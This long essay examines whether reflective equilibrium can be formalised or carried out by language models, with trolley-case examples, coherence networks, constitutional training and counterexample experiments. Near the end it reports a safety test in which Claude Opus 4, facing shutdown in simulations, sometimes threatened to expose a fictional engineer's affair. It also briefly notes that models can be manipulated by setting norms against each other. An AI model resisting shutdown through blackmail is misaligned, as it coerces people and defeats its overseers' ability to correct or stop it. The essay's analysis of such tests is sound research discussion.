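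He instead compares comprehensive theories, which answer every question the reasoner has about the topic. She is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the laws of probability and everything she accepts follows from a comprehensive theory that is more probable, by those credences, than any other comprehensive theory. He compares only comprehensive theories because a theory with less content is usually more probable, so the emptiest theory would otherwise rank highest.

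Suppose the reasoner's only questions are about the three trolley verdicts, and she divides her confidence among four sets of answers:

| May the judge frame? | May the bystander divert? | May anyone push? | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.15 |

Her credence that the bystander may divert the trolley is 0.65, the sum of the last three rows. But the first row is the most probable set of answers, so she accepts that the bystander must not divert it. Dellsén counts this as an advantage, because philosophers often accept an implausible verdict for the sake of a theory that is plausible as a whole. She can accept the verdict without becoming more confident in it.

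This version takes the strength of each judgment into account, whereas Beisbart and colleagues treat all starting judgments as equally firm. The claims the reasoner accepts are provably consistent, but a fixed point of the weighted-score model may not be. The reasoner also doesn't need a separate number for simplicity. Dellsén cites work arguing that, on plausible assumptions about people's credences, simpler and more unified theories are more probable.

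But those assumptions now replace the weight, so a reasoner whose credences don't favour simple theories can be in equilibrium with a messy one. The definition also doesn't require her to stay close to her starting point, so someone who replaced her credences with arbitrary ones that obeyed the laws of probability would be in equilibrium too. Dellsén aims only to define the final state, not to explain how a reasoner should reach it. He also assumes that she has credences about comprehensive theories that nobody has yet formulated.

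The result can also depend on which questions she asks. Suppose she adds the question of why the bystander must not divert the trolley, if he must not, and finds two reasons about equally probable. The first row then divides into two theories with credences of 0.18 and 0.17. If the new question doesn't divide the second row, that row becomes the most probable at 0.30, and she accepts that the bystander may divert the trolley, even though her credences about what he may do haven't changed. A person's questions come from her own interests, but a machine's designer would have to write its list of questions or give it a rule for generating them.

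### How large the search is

In the weighted-score model, a reasoner can accept a sentence, accept its negation, or accept neither. Seven sentences therefore allow 3⁷ − 1, or 2,186, non-empty sets of judgments that don't include both a sentence and its negation. Fifty sentences allow about 7 × 10²³, and a computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 23 million years to check them all. A search for the global optimum has even more candidates because it has to consider pairs of judgment sets and theories.

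Under its rules, the program goes through all these sets whenever it revises the judgments, but a programmer could avoid most of that work. Once the theory is fixed, the only judgments in doubt are the initial ones that it contradicts or fails to imply. Keeping any one of these lowers account by the same amount, and giving any one up lowers faithfulness by the same amount. The program therefore only has to determine how many to keep. With fifty sentences, it has at most 51 totals to compare.

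Finding the theory is harder, because the program has to work out whether each candidate is consistent and what it implies. The designer could limit theories to at most three principles, which leaves 161,800 candidates from a pool of fifty sentences and their negations. A computer can check that many, but the program would never consider theories with more principles.

Constraint networks have fewer combinations because each element is either accepted or rejected. Still, 100 elements can be divided in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is more than 10³⁰. Elijah Millgram conjectured in 1991 that no efficient method could solve such problems in general, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that maximising coherence is NP-hard.

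A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also provide efficient methods for a large family of other problems, known as NP-complete. A method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The number of steps in an exhaustive search grows like 2ⁿ. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

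Thagard and Verbeurgt's proof uses MAX CUT, a known hard problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. MAX CUT is the same as a coherence problem with only negative constraints, so an efficient method for every coherence problem would also solve every case of MAX CUT efficiently. The result is about the hardest cases, and some networks, like the trolley one, are easy to solve.

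The proof doesn't cover the weighted-score model, but that model also involves a hard computational problem. Each argument in the user's list rules out some combinations of sentences. Checking whether a theory is consistent with all of the arguments is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

### Approximate answers

Besides exhaustive search, Thagard and Verbeurgt describe four ways to look for a good division without checking them all.

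- The incremental method takes the elements one at a time and puts each where it adds more weight, without going back.
- The connectionist method turns elements into units in a simple neural network and constraints into links that excite or inhibit them. The units adjust one another until they settle, and the active ones count as accepted.
- The greedy method starts from a random division and repeatedly moves whichever element raises the total most.
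- Semidefinite programming solves an easier version of the problem and rounds the solution to a division. It guarantees at least 87.8% of the highest possible total.

The result of the incremental method depends heavily on the order in which it takes the sentences. In the trolley network with a bonus of 1, the order 1, 3, 4, 2 gives Thomson's position. In the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the program accepts sentence 2, rejects sentence 4 because the two conflict, and then finds that accepting either of sentences 1 and 3 would add the same weight as rejecting it. Thagard and Verbeurgt's rule rejects an element in a tie, so the program rejects both, though nothing the reasoner believed counted against them, and accepts only that the bystander may divert the trolley.

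The other three methods do better. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that their connectionist programs settled in under 200 rounds, even on networks with more than 400 units and 10,000 links. Apart from ties, the greedy and semidefinite methods gave equivalent results on the examples they compared. These results are encouraging, but the connectionist method is not guaranteed to settle or to find the best division, and agreement among approximate methods is weaker evidence than comparison with the true optimum.

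A high score also doesn't ensure that the verdicts are nearly right. Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a division with close to the highest total can be arbitrarily different from the best one. If the bonus in the trolley network is reduced to half a point, Thomson's position scores 5 and its exact reverse scores 4.5, which is 90% of the maximum. A method that guaranteed 87.8% could return the reverse, which gets all four answers wrong. The answers matter more than the total for a moral reasoner. Blokpoel and van Rooij add that no efficient method can guarantee getting all but a fixed number of the answers right, unless the problems thought to be hard can be solved efficiently after all.

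### Piecemeal revision

A program can also save work by changing its attitude to only one sentence per step, as two of Freivogel and Cacean's variants do. With fifty sentences, it would compare only 100 possible changes at each step, since each sentence has two other possible attitudes. Each change is easy to explain afterwards.

A greedy program that changes one sentence at a time gets stuck when an improvement requires two changes together. Suppose the trolley network starts from the reasoner's actual judgments, with sentences 1, 2 and 3 accepted, sentence 4 rejected and the bonus at 1, for a total of 5. Accepting sentence 4 leaves the total at 5, and rejecting sentence 2 lowers it to 2. Making both changes would raise it to 6, but no single change raises it, so the program stops at 5. This is probably one reason why Freivogel and Cacean's one-sentence variants stopped short of a global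 optimum more often than the full-search ones. For pools much larger than theirs, exhaustive search is infeasible, so it can't show how far a program falls short of the optimum.

One remedy is to run the program many times from different starting points and keep the best result. Each run can still measure faithfulness against the reasoner's real judgments. Another remedy, simulated annealing, lets the program sometimes accept a worse position so that it doesn't get stuck. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks a position is justified by the steps the reasoner took to reach it.

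### Cost or choice of formalisation

The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for a machine that tries to bring thousands of beliefs into equilibrium at once, as the wide form seems to require. It is only a minor obstacle for a single topic with a few dozen sentences, where restricted theories and repeated searches can work reasonably well. Faster computers and better algorithms will also help somewhat.

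Neither will help with the choice of formalisation, which is the harder obstacle. Every calculation on the four trolley sentences is instant, yet the verdict on the bystander depends on the weights in Beisbart and colleagues' model, on the bonus in the constraint network and on the list of questions in Dellsén's. Each approach also needs someone, or perhaps a language model, to write the sentences and specify how they bear on one another. A cautious designer could run all three, leave out the network with no bonus, and keep only the verdicts that hold under every other setting tried here. The machine would then conclude, as the reasoner believed at the start, that the judge must not frame the innocent person and that no one may push the man off the bridge, but it would have no answer about the bystander.

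## What language models add, and what has been tried

A language model can do much of the work these formal approaches leave to the user. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The usual description of reflective equilibrium leaves six things open, and a language model can help with four of them: the starting judgments, a format for them, candidate principles, and a way to work out what a principle implies. It can't by itself provide the other two, a rule for resolving conflicts and a stopping condition.

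### What a model can supply

With a language model, the user no longer needs a fixed pool of sentences. If she asks whether the bystander may divert the trolley, the model gives a verdict in ordinary language, and it will do the same for as many variations as she cares to describe. (Where those verdicts come from, and which way they lean, is a separate problem.)

A model can also propose principles. One trained on the philosophical literature on trolley problems can suggest the principle about killing as a means, which Freivogel's pool lacked, along with several rival principles. It can define a term partway through, as Rechnitzer did with "precautionary measures", without anyone restarting the run.

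Finally, the user can ask a model instead of listing the valid arguments herself. Given a principle and a description of the footbridge, a model can judge whether pushing the man uses him as a means, and it can fill in facts she forgot to state, such as that the fall would kill him. There is some evidence that models are good at this sort of checking. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Reflect* that models are better at identifying when a response breaks a principle than at writing a compliant response. But a model, unlike the user's list, may answer differently when she rewords the case.

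Weights are harder to get from a model. If a user asks how much simplicity should count against fit, the model will produce a number, but that number has no more authority than one she made up, and she still has to decide whether to use it. Philosophers can't settle the matter either. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes philosophers as giving intuitions substantial but finite weight, and says they can differ over which way of harmonising intuitions and principles to endorse. A model trained on their writing has learned from all sides of that disagreement.

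Deciding when to stop is similarly difficult. A model will nearly always produce another objection if asked, so a new objection is weak evidence that the work is unfinished.

*Belief Engine* (2026) separates reading arguments from updating beliefs in simulated debates. A language model determines which side each argument supports, with 96.9% accuracy on clean inputs containing one argument. The system records the debater's belief as the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. Researchers specify what counts as evidence, how far it moves the belief and how strongly the initial commitments persist. The last setting works much like the weight on faithfulness in Beisbart and colleagues' model, and people still set it. When the developers replayed a set of debates, a single group of settings did not suit the whole population of debaters.

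### Networks built by a model and split by a solver

Building one of Thagard and Verbeurgt's coherence networks requires a person to decide which sentences fit together and which conflict. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, observe that people have almost always done this by hand. They tested whether language models could do it instead, leaving a conventional algorithm to find the best division into accepted and rejected sentences, a step they call coherence-driven inference.

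The researchers first generated 76 networks of 5 to 23 elements each, then wrote statements to match each network, so that they had correct answers to compare with the model's. The statements are simple. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". The model received only the statements and had to label each pair as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated.

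Huntsman and Thomas scored the labels from 0 to 1, roughly the share of pairs labelled correctly. In sparse networks, where about a fifth of the pairs were linked, the best three models (o1-mini, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored about 0.9. In dense networks, where about three quarters were linked, they scored about 0.6 to 0.7. The weakest model, Phi-4, scored about 0.4 on both. Making the statements less certain hardly changed the results. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

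A score of 0.9 still leaves many mistakes. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, so about 19 labels would be wrong, and at the 0.65 score for a dense network about 66 would be. One mistake can be enough to change a verdict. Suppose a model missed the conflict between sentence 4 (let five die if saving them requires killing one) and sentence 2 (the bystander may divert the trolley). The solver would then accept all four trolley sentences, including the contradiction, and assign them the highest possible coherence score. The test statements were also much easier to judge than moral ones, since nobody disputes whether a room can be hot and cold at once. Huntsman and Thomas do report that ChatGPT 4 rated the consistency of pairs of statements better than a skilled person did, but their evidence is a single case study.

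Their approach helps with two faults in the older networks. They describe a more general version that can link three or more sentences at once, so it could express the conflict among sentence 4, "the fall would kill the man" and "someone may push him". They also suggest breaking the tie between a division and its exact reverse, when no observations or firm prior conclusions favour either, by accepting the side with more internal coherence. In the trolley network without a bonus, this would select sentences 1, 3 and 4 over sentence 2 alone. However, it would also favour a tightly connected set of bad principles over a few unconnected good ones.

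*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) removes another manual step by having models extract the propositions from written arguments before they build the network. The method is meant for legal reasoning and for analyzing legislation and policy. Computing the best division is mechanical once the network exists, so the whole procedure can run without a person, except that someone still has to decide how much to trust the initial judgments.

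### Training toward consistency

Earlier work tried to make the model's own beliefs consistent without a separate solver. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained models on artificial texts by simulated authors. Although each author's beliefs were consistent, the models' beliefs were not, because a model tended to base its belief in each sentence on how often the simulated authors asserted it.

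Here is how that can happen with three authors writing about the trolley:

| | One must let five die if saving them requires killing one | Diverting the trolley is killing | The bystander may divert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Author B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Author C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each author's row is consistent, but the majority's row is contradictory. To fix this, Betz and Richardson took inspiration from reflective equilibrium and trained the model further on material derived from its own beliefs. This reduced the inconsistency, and the model eventually settled on a new set of beliefs. The experiment is useful for diagnosing inconsistency in real models, since they learn from texts by far more than three authors. But it aimed at logical consistency, which is only part of what reflective equilibrium requires.

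Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to advice with ReEQ, a method that tests language models for ethically inconsistent suggestions and mitigates them. Inconsistency is an attractive target for engineers because they can detect it without knowing the right answer. If a model advises one nurse to report a colleague's mistake and another in the same position to keep quiet, at least one piece of advice is wrong. But a model that gave both nurses the same bad advice would pass any such test.

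*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) goes further. It treats methods by which models improve themselves as ways of increasing coherence, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness in theory and in experiments. If the link holds, it gives reflective equilibrium some of the support that its critics say it lacks. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. Extending the result to the bystander would require an argument that coherence also leads toward truth in ethics, which defenders of the method and critics such as Singer disagree about.

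### Brophy's comparison

Matthew Brophy, a philosopher at High Point University, argues that companies already do something like wide reflective equilibrium when they train language models. His main example is Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the first phase, a model criticises and revises its own responses using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and is then trained on the revisions. In the second, an AI system uses the same principles to judge which responses are better, and the model is trained to produce responses like those. Other companies rely more on people to rank responses.

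*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) maps language model training onto Daniels's three sets. The raw, contradictory training text corresponds to a person's initial moral reactions. Human rankings and hand-picked examples correspond to considered judgments, because people have filtered them. The constitution, the training objectives and the model's learned behaviour correspond to principles. Background theories include ethical theory, law, science and the model's general knowledge. Repeated rounds of training and correction correspond to equilibration.

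Most evaluations test only whether a model's output agrees with human values. Brophy thinks the process behind the output also matters. If that process systematically checks for errors, searches for coherence and allows its theory to change, he thinks it could give the model's behaviour some of the justification that reflective equilibrium gives a person's beliefs.

The mapping is loose in places. The constitution appears among the principles in Brophy's table and also among the background theories. When he discusses red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, the model's responses are the considered judgments, although elsewhere the human rankings are. These choices affect the argument, because whether principles ever change depends on what counts as a principle. It helps to ask of each item who changes it and in response to what:

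| Item | Place in Brophy's mapping | Who or what changes it | In response to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Initial judgments | Developers | Their own standards for data |
| Human rankings and examples | Considered judgments | Developers and the people they hire | Their own judgment and instructions |
| Constitution | Principles, or background theories | Developers | Test results, criticism, their own views |
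| Learned behaviour | Principles | The training algorithm | Rankings and the constitution |
| Responses | Considered judgments, in red teaming | The model | The constitution |

During training, only the last two items change, and they change to fit the items above them. If the constitution is the principle and the responses are the judgments, training revises the judgments to fit the principle. If the rankings are the judgments and the learned behaviour is the principle, training revises the principle to fit the judgments. Either way, training corrects only one side. Each side can correct the other only when developers look at what the model does and decide that the constitution was wrong.

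Brophy acknowledges that constitutions may be fixed, that a constitution lacks the independent support Daniels required of background theories, and that designers, not the model, do the real reflecting. To make the process two-way, he proposes automatically scoring contradictions between responses and principles. Persistently bad scores would lead people to review the constitution. This would be an improvement, but a contradiction doesn't show whether the response or the principle is at fault, so reviewers would still have to decide which to revise, a choice Rawls left to the reasoner.

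His claim about justification is therefore premature. The training process checks for errors and seeks a kind of coherence, but only the company is open to changing the principles. If anyone is using reflective equilibrium here, it is the developers, who use the model to see what their principles lead to.

Anthropic uses the term differently, for a model's endorsement of values that are already written down. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the document's core values on reflection while continuing to explore its own views. The company acknowledges that training on the document shapes that endorsement and doesn't treat it as strong evidence that the document is right. It also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees and may change its approach as a result. Claude's judgments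 could then affect the principles, though people would still decide whether they did.

### Principles that stay fixed

The method that Bell and colleagues call Reflect makes the one-way pattern easy to see, because it involves no training. It runs each time a user asks something:

1. The model receives the whole constitution and the user's question, and writes a response.
2. The model rates that response against each principle from 1 to 5.
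3. If every rating is at least 3, the user gets the response as it is.
4. If any rating is below 3, the model criticises the response, rewrites it once, and the user gets the new version.

Bell and colleagues tested this with several models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral. They report that it helps models conform to a variety of constitutions, mainly by reducing rare but serious violations, without hurting performance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. This is useful for a hospital or school that wants a model to follow its rules.

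Suppose the constitution contained sentence 4. If a model first wrote that the bystander may divert the trolley, it would rate that answer low and rewrite it to say that he must let the five die. It would do this however many people found the new answer absurd and however many similar cases gave the same result. The method also judges each response separately, so it never assembles the set of verdicts that might count against a principle. Bell and colleagues take the principles as an input and adopt no position on which ones are correct.

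*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model in the process itself. Each training question comes with a constitution, a set of principles drawn at random from a large pool that people supplied, so the model must learn to reason from whatever principles it is given. The model writes a draft, examines it against each principle and then writes a final answer, which leaves a record that a person can check. The skill carries over to principles that were not in the training data.

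A reasoner using reflective equilibrium needs that skill, since she has to work out what a principle would commit her to before she decides whether to accept it. But she also prefers some principles to others because they make better sense of what she believes. A model trained to follow any constitution equally well has learned not to have such preferences. Its developers probably want this, since few companies would like a model that rejected their rules after reflection.

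### Optimisation toward a set objective

A more general objection is that training is optimisation, not reflective equilibrium. In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) accept that comparing the two is useful for thinking about how training reconciles competing moral aims, but they warn against taking the comparison literally. Optimisation searches for the best solution to a formally specified objective, whereas reflective equilibrium involves revising the principles and judgments themselves.

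As stated, the objection would also rule out Beisbart and colleagues' program, the most careful formal version of reflective equilibrium available, because it too maximises a score that someone specified in advance. The difference lies in what the program can change.

Asscher and Musolesi's own example of training shows this. A developer wants a model that gives legal advice to break a client's confidence at a lower level of danger to others than it does now. She trains it to maximise

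α × (agreement with the desired ethics) − β × (distance from the model's existing behaviour)

where α and β are weights and the distance measures how much the model's probabilities for its possible responses have changed. The second term resembles faithfulness, since it penalises departures from the starting point. The first resembles account, with one important difference. In Beisbart and colleagues' program, the theory can change to fit the judgments. Here the desired ethics is part of the score, so the model can only change its behaviour to match. If clients stopped telling the model anything important because it was too ready to report them, that might be a reason to move the threshold back up, but nothing in the formula would do so.

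So the objection works against training that builds the principles into the objective, but it doesn't rule out optimisation in general. A designer could have a language model propose both principles and verdicts, then use a program to search for the combination that scores best. On Beisbart and colleagues' view, that would be a version of the method, but it would not fit Elgin's version, which rules out a fixed score.

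### Whether repeated revision settles

If principles can change, repeated revision might never settle. The largest test of this with language models is Drucker and Mahowald's *The Counterexample Game* (2026). One copy of a model looks for a counterexample to a definition, another copy repairs the definition, and the process repeats.

They used twenty concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each. The definition of "game" was an activity done for fun. A model objected that a stressed professional poker player isn't having fun but is still playing a game, and everyone who rated this counterexample accepted it. In one set of runs, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds, with 6,000 rounds in total. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds per run, with 1,200 in total. The models saw the whole history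 in half the runs and only the current definition in the other half.

The results for the 50-round runs, as rated by Opus 4.5, were poor:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

Accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The later definitions tended to become lists of special cases. Seeing the history made no real difference. Some concepts kept a stable core. Nearly every definition of forgiving, for example, included giving up resentment. Other concepts did not, and the requirement that an expert understand principles, as well as know a lot, entered or left the definition about four times in each ten-round run.

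The true figures for counterexamples are probably worse. Five people, including both researchers, rated 60 of the early counterexamples and accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. People also disagreed with one another, but when a person and the model disagreed, the model was nearly always the one that accepted the counterexample.

Bell and colleagues' method keeps the principles fixed and revises the verdicts, while Drucker and Mahowald's revises definitions to fit fixed verdicts. Their repair model is given a counterexample and told to revise the definition, so it can't reject the counterexample. Four of the five people who considered whether children's make-believe without rules counts as a game said that it doesn't. A reasoner using reflective equilibrium could agree with them and keep her definition unchanged. Some of the growth in the definitions' length may therefore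 come from the design of the experiment, since the models were revising definitions that didn't need it.

Letting the model reject counterexamples might reduce this, but would again raise the question of when to reject them. A penalty for length would also help, but would require choosing a weight. Drucker and Mahowald also studied definitions, not moral principles, and definitions leave out much that matters in ethics, including the force of a conviction that something is wrong. Their experiment shows that a model's repeated criticism and repair is not enough to make it settle, and that the improvement may be over after two rounds. It leaves open whether a model allowed to revise in both directions would settle.

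There is a mathematical condition under which revision must settle. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, uses it to study how a system that rewrites itself might keep its goals stable, which he regards as roughly an interpretation of Rawls's idea. Let F be one round of revision, and let d measure the distance between two positions. If there is a number c below 1 such that

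d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for every pair of positions x and y, then each round brings any two positions closer together. A standard theorem says that, if the space of positions has no gaps, exactly one position is left unchanged by F, and repeated revision approaches it from any starting point. If c is one half, ten rounds reduce any distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

The condition is too strong for most versions of reflective equilibrium because it allows only one fixed point. With some weights, Beisbart and colleagues' program has at least two in the trolley case, the one where it stops and a better one it misses. If a revision rule met the condition and did not itself refer back to the initial judgments, everyone would end in the same place whatever they first believed. Some would welcome that, but Elgin would not. Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and he remarks that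 reflective equilibrium isn't defined precisely enough to give much practical guidance.

### Describing an equilibrium and having one

A language model can write a convincing account of an equilibrium in one go. Asked to apply the method to the trolley cases, it can list its judgments, consider two principles, give up one judgment with apparent reluctance and conclude that everything now fits. Many published examples of moral reasoning have roughly this shape, so a model can produce the text without having revised anything. The text might still be good philosophy, but the model may not judge the next case accordingly.

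The simplest test is to ask again in a new conversation. If the model concluded that the bystander must let the five die, it should give the same answer about a runaway mine cart or a drone. If it reverts to the common view that he may divert the trolley, the equilibrium existed only in the transcript. A system could reasonably keep its conclusions in a written record and consult it each time, as people consult their notes, but the designer would then have to test the record too. Developers could also train the conclusions into the model. Bell and colleagues found that pairs of first and revised responses make useful training data, although such training teaches a model which responses to give and may not teach it why.

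A second test uses a series of slightly different cases. Asscher and Musolesi recommend this for finding where a model draws a line, for example by gradually raising the danger that a client's secret poses to other people. If the model's stated principle puts the line at imminent danger, its verdicts should change at about that point. In the footbridge case, a designer can make the fall harmless, or replace the man with a heavy sandbag, and check that the verdict changes when the principle implies it should. She can also change only the man's name and check that the verdict stays the same.

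A researcher can also test whether a model's verdicts hold up under pressure. *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* argues that current training gives models shallow dispositions and no genuine capacity for normative deliberation. On this view, models can't reliably recognise and resolve conflicts between norms, so people can manipulate them by setting one norm against another, and newer models that reason at length before answering are still vulnerable. But verdicts shouldn't be immovable, since reflective equilibrium requires reasoners to change their minds for good reasons. The test therefore needs two versions. In one, someone repeats a demand more insistently, and the verdict should stay the same. In the other, someone offers a relevant new argument, and the verdict may change, as long as the model's verdicts on similar cases change with it.

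A record that a verdict changed doesn't show why it changed. *Belief Engine* found that scoring a simulated debater's stance from outside didn't reveal how the stance had been updated. In that system the process can be inspected because the updates follow written rules. With an ordinary language model, a designer has to infer the process by removing one reason at a time and seeing which verdicts change. The model's own explanation is weak evidence because, as Brophy points out, it may be a plausible story composed afterwards.

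The most demanding test is whether a model's actions match its stated judgments. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in simulations where Claude Opus 4 faced being shut down, it sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. Brophy interprets this as a disequilibrium between the model's principles and its judgments under stress. It might equally mean that the principles governed what the model wrote in ordinary conversations but had much less influence on what it did in the simulation. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could ask the model in a separate conversation whether such a threat would be permissible. If it said no, its stated judgment would conflict with its behaviour, and making its stated judgments agree with one another would not remove that conflict.

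Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affects philosophers' judgments too, so requiring a model to be unaffected by order would hold it to a higher standard than trained humans meet. A fairer test would give the model and philosophers the same cases in the same shuffled orders and compare how often each changes its verdict.

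## How the starting judgments shape the result

Shuffling the cases shows whether a reasoner's verdicts are stable, but a stable verdict can still be a bad one. Conclusions reached by reflective equilibrium depend on the judgments the reasoner started with, and a long-standing objection to the method is that she has no reason to trust those starting judgments.

### The credibility objection

The American philosopher Richard Brandt pressed this objection in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). It has three steps:

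1. Coherence can strengthen judgments that already have some credibility, but it can't create credibility from nothing.
2. A person's confidence in a moral judgment is no reason to think it credible, and the method gives no other reason.
3. So her judgments and principles could agree perfectly and still have no credibility at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Brandt's complaint that nobody has shown why "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities". It adds that the outcome of reflective equilibrium might be "coherent fiction". Removing every inconsistency from the Sherlock Holmes stories would not make Holmes real.

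Philosophers often explain the claim about coherence with witnesses, an example C. I. Lewis used in 1946. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and several witnesses who haven't spoken to one another all say that it is true. If each witness is right with probability r, then once n of them agree, the probability that the claim is true is

rⁿ ÷ (rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ)

| Witnesses who agree | Each right 50% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Right 60% of the time, but all copying the same witness |
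|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | 60% |

Agreement among witnesses adds no support if each does no better than a coin flip. If each does slightly better, their agreement soon becomes convincing as their number grows, unless they are copying one another. The comparison with starting judgments is loose, because judgments about three different trolley cases aren't three reports of one fact. But defenders of reflective equilibrium, including Baumberger and Brun, often accept that starting judgments need some credibility of their own before agreement among them can add support.

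The two sides disagree mainly about whether moral judgments have any credibility to begin with. A chemist can explain why her thermometer reading is credible, because she knows how heat moves the mercury and how light carries the image to her eye. There is no agreed explanation of this kind for the judgment that no one may push the man off the bridge. Daniels replied in 1979 that the chemist's explanation comes from accepted scientific theories, so it is premature to demand a moral counterpart before moral theory is as far advanced. This is a fair answer to someone who wants the explanation at the outset, but it leaves the credibility of moral judgments unexplained.

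Knight argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any way of justifying them, including the rivals to reflective equilibrium, has to appeal to human judgment somewhere. Someone who prefers self-evident premises, as Singer does, has to explain why seeming self-evident makes a premise credible. But the argument doesn't show that anyone's judgments are credible, and a moral sceptic could accept all of it and conclude that no moral view is justified.

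A program is in a worse position than a person here. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) compares Beisbart and colleagues' formal model with the informal accounts of the method and finds one clear gap. The informal accounts require some judgments to be credible independently of the rest, but the model doesn't represent this. A programmer could give each judgment a number for its credibility, but she would have to decide whether the number is a probability and whether it can change during a run. Freivogel doesn't consider the gap serious, because the faithfulness score already ties the result to the starting judgments. But that score penalises the loss of any starting judgment equally, whether or not the judgment was credible.

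### Random killing and the case for a filter

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrated the objection with someone who judges that killing people at random is morally required. She is calm and well informed, has nothing to gain, and feels certain. Her judgment passes Rawls's test for considered judgments because the test concerns only the circumstances in which a person judges. If she then finds principles that account for her judgment, she is on her way to an equilibrium that includes a requirement to kill at random.

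Kelly and McGrath's remedy is to admit only judgments that the person is justified in holding. A milder rule would exclude only judgments that are inconsistent or rest on factual errors, but it wouldn't rule out the random killer's judgments, which need not have either flaw. Gerald Gaus defended the stricter rule, arguing that clearly unjustified beliefs are, if anything, liabilities.

To apply the stricter filter, a reasoner has to know which moral judgments are justified before she starts, but many people turned to reflective equilibrium to find that out. Someone programming the filter would have to write a test for justified moral judgments. In practice, the test would probably consist of her own moral views, and the program couldn't revise them.

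Filters can also remove the judgments a reasoner most needs. Knight describes a person with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty, though he has little confidence in either and no clear idea of what they involve. Rawls's filter lets him discard judgments he holds with little confidence, so it would remove the only views that might have led him to better ones. Kelly and McGrath's filter is different, but it could also remove these faint sympathies if they didn't yet count as justified.

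Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue that the method becomes stronger if it lets suspect judgments in and assesses them along with everything else. They think critics focus too much on the starting conditions and overlook the method's holistic and social sides. The social side should help with the random killer, since other people would ask her why she thinks random killing is required when she condemns other murders. A program running alone would not face such questions unless its designer arranged for someone to ask them.

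Scanlon also thinks the justification comes from the process. Someone who follows the method learns more about her judgments, and may change them, as she looks for principles that would account for them. The encyclopedia adds that a person who has done this usually has a more credible view than someone whose opinions are few, contradictory and untested. That comparison seems right, but it is less reassuring about the random killer, who may finish with a more orderly defence of random killing.

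Knight compares someone who reaches a perverse equilibrium to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism. The scientist may appear to follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, yet nobody concludes that scientific procedure is worthless. The analogy defends the method, but it also implies that following the method isn't enough to make a person's views reasonable. Yuri Cath is more accepting of perverse equilibria and suggests that they may not be unreasonable for people who start from beliefs radically unlike ours.

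### A gambler whose rules and inferences agree

The gambler in Goodman's story could correct herself because her expectation that black was due clashed with a rule she cared about more. In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett described a reasoner who expects black after a run of reds and also accepts, on reflection, the rule that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. Her rule and her inferences agree, so on Goodman's account both are justified.

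Such a person is plausible. Stich and Nisbett quoted an 1874 logic textbook by Henry Coppée, who had reflected on dice throws enough to publish his view of them. He taught that if a face of a die has not come up in very many throws, its chances of coming up keep increasing.

Stich and Nisbett concluded that a person's own equilibrium can't be what justifies her inferences, and proposed using the equilibrium of the experts she recognises instead. Their proposal gives the right result for a modern gambler who defers to statisticians, but not for a reader in 1874 who deferred to Coppée, whose logic textbook endorsed the gambler's fallacy.

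Wide reflective equilibrium gives a better answer because it lets the gambler bring in evidence from outside her rules. Suppose she looks at 10,000 spins of a fair roulette wheel on which 18 of the 37 pockets are red. About 130 of those spins will come directly after six reds in a row. Her rule predicts that noticeably few of these will be red, but slightly under half will be, the same proportion as in the other spins. A program could run this test quickly. She could still explain away the result for one wheel, but she would need a new explanation for every other wheel she tested.

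The random killer can't make any such comparison, because a record of past cases shows how often a type of killing was wrong only if someone has already judged those cases. The gambler's example therefore counts strongly against the narrow form and only weakly against the wide form, while Kelly and McGrath's example is a problem for both.

### The coherent monster

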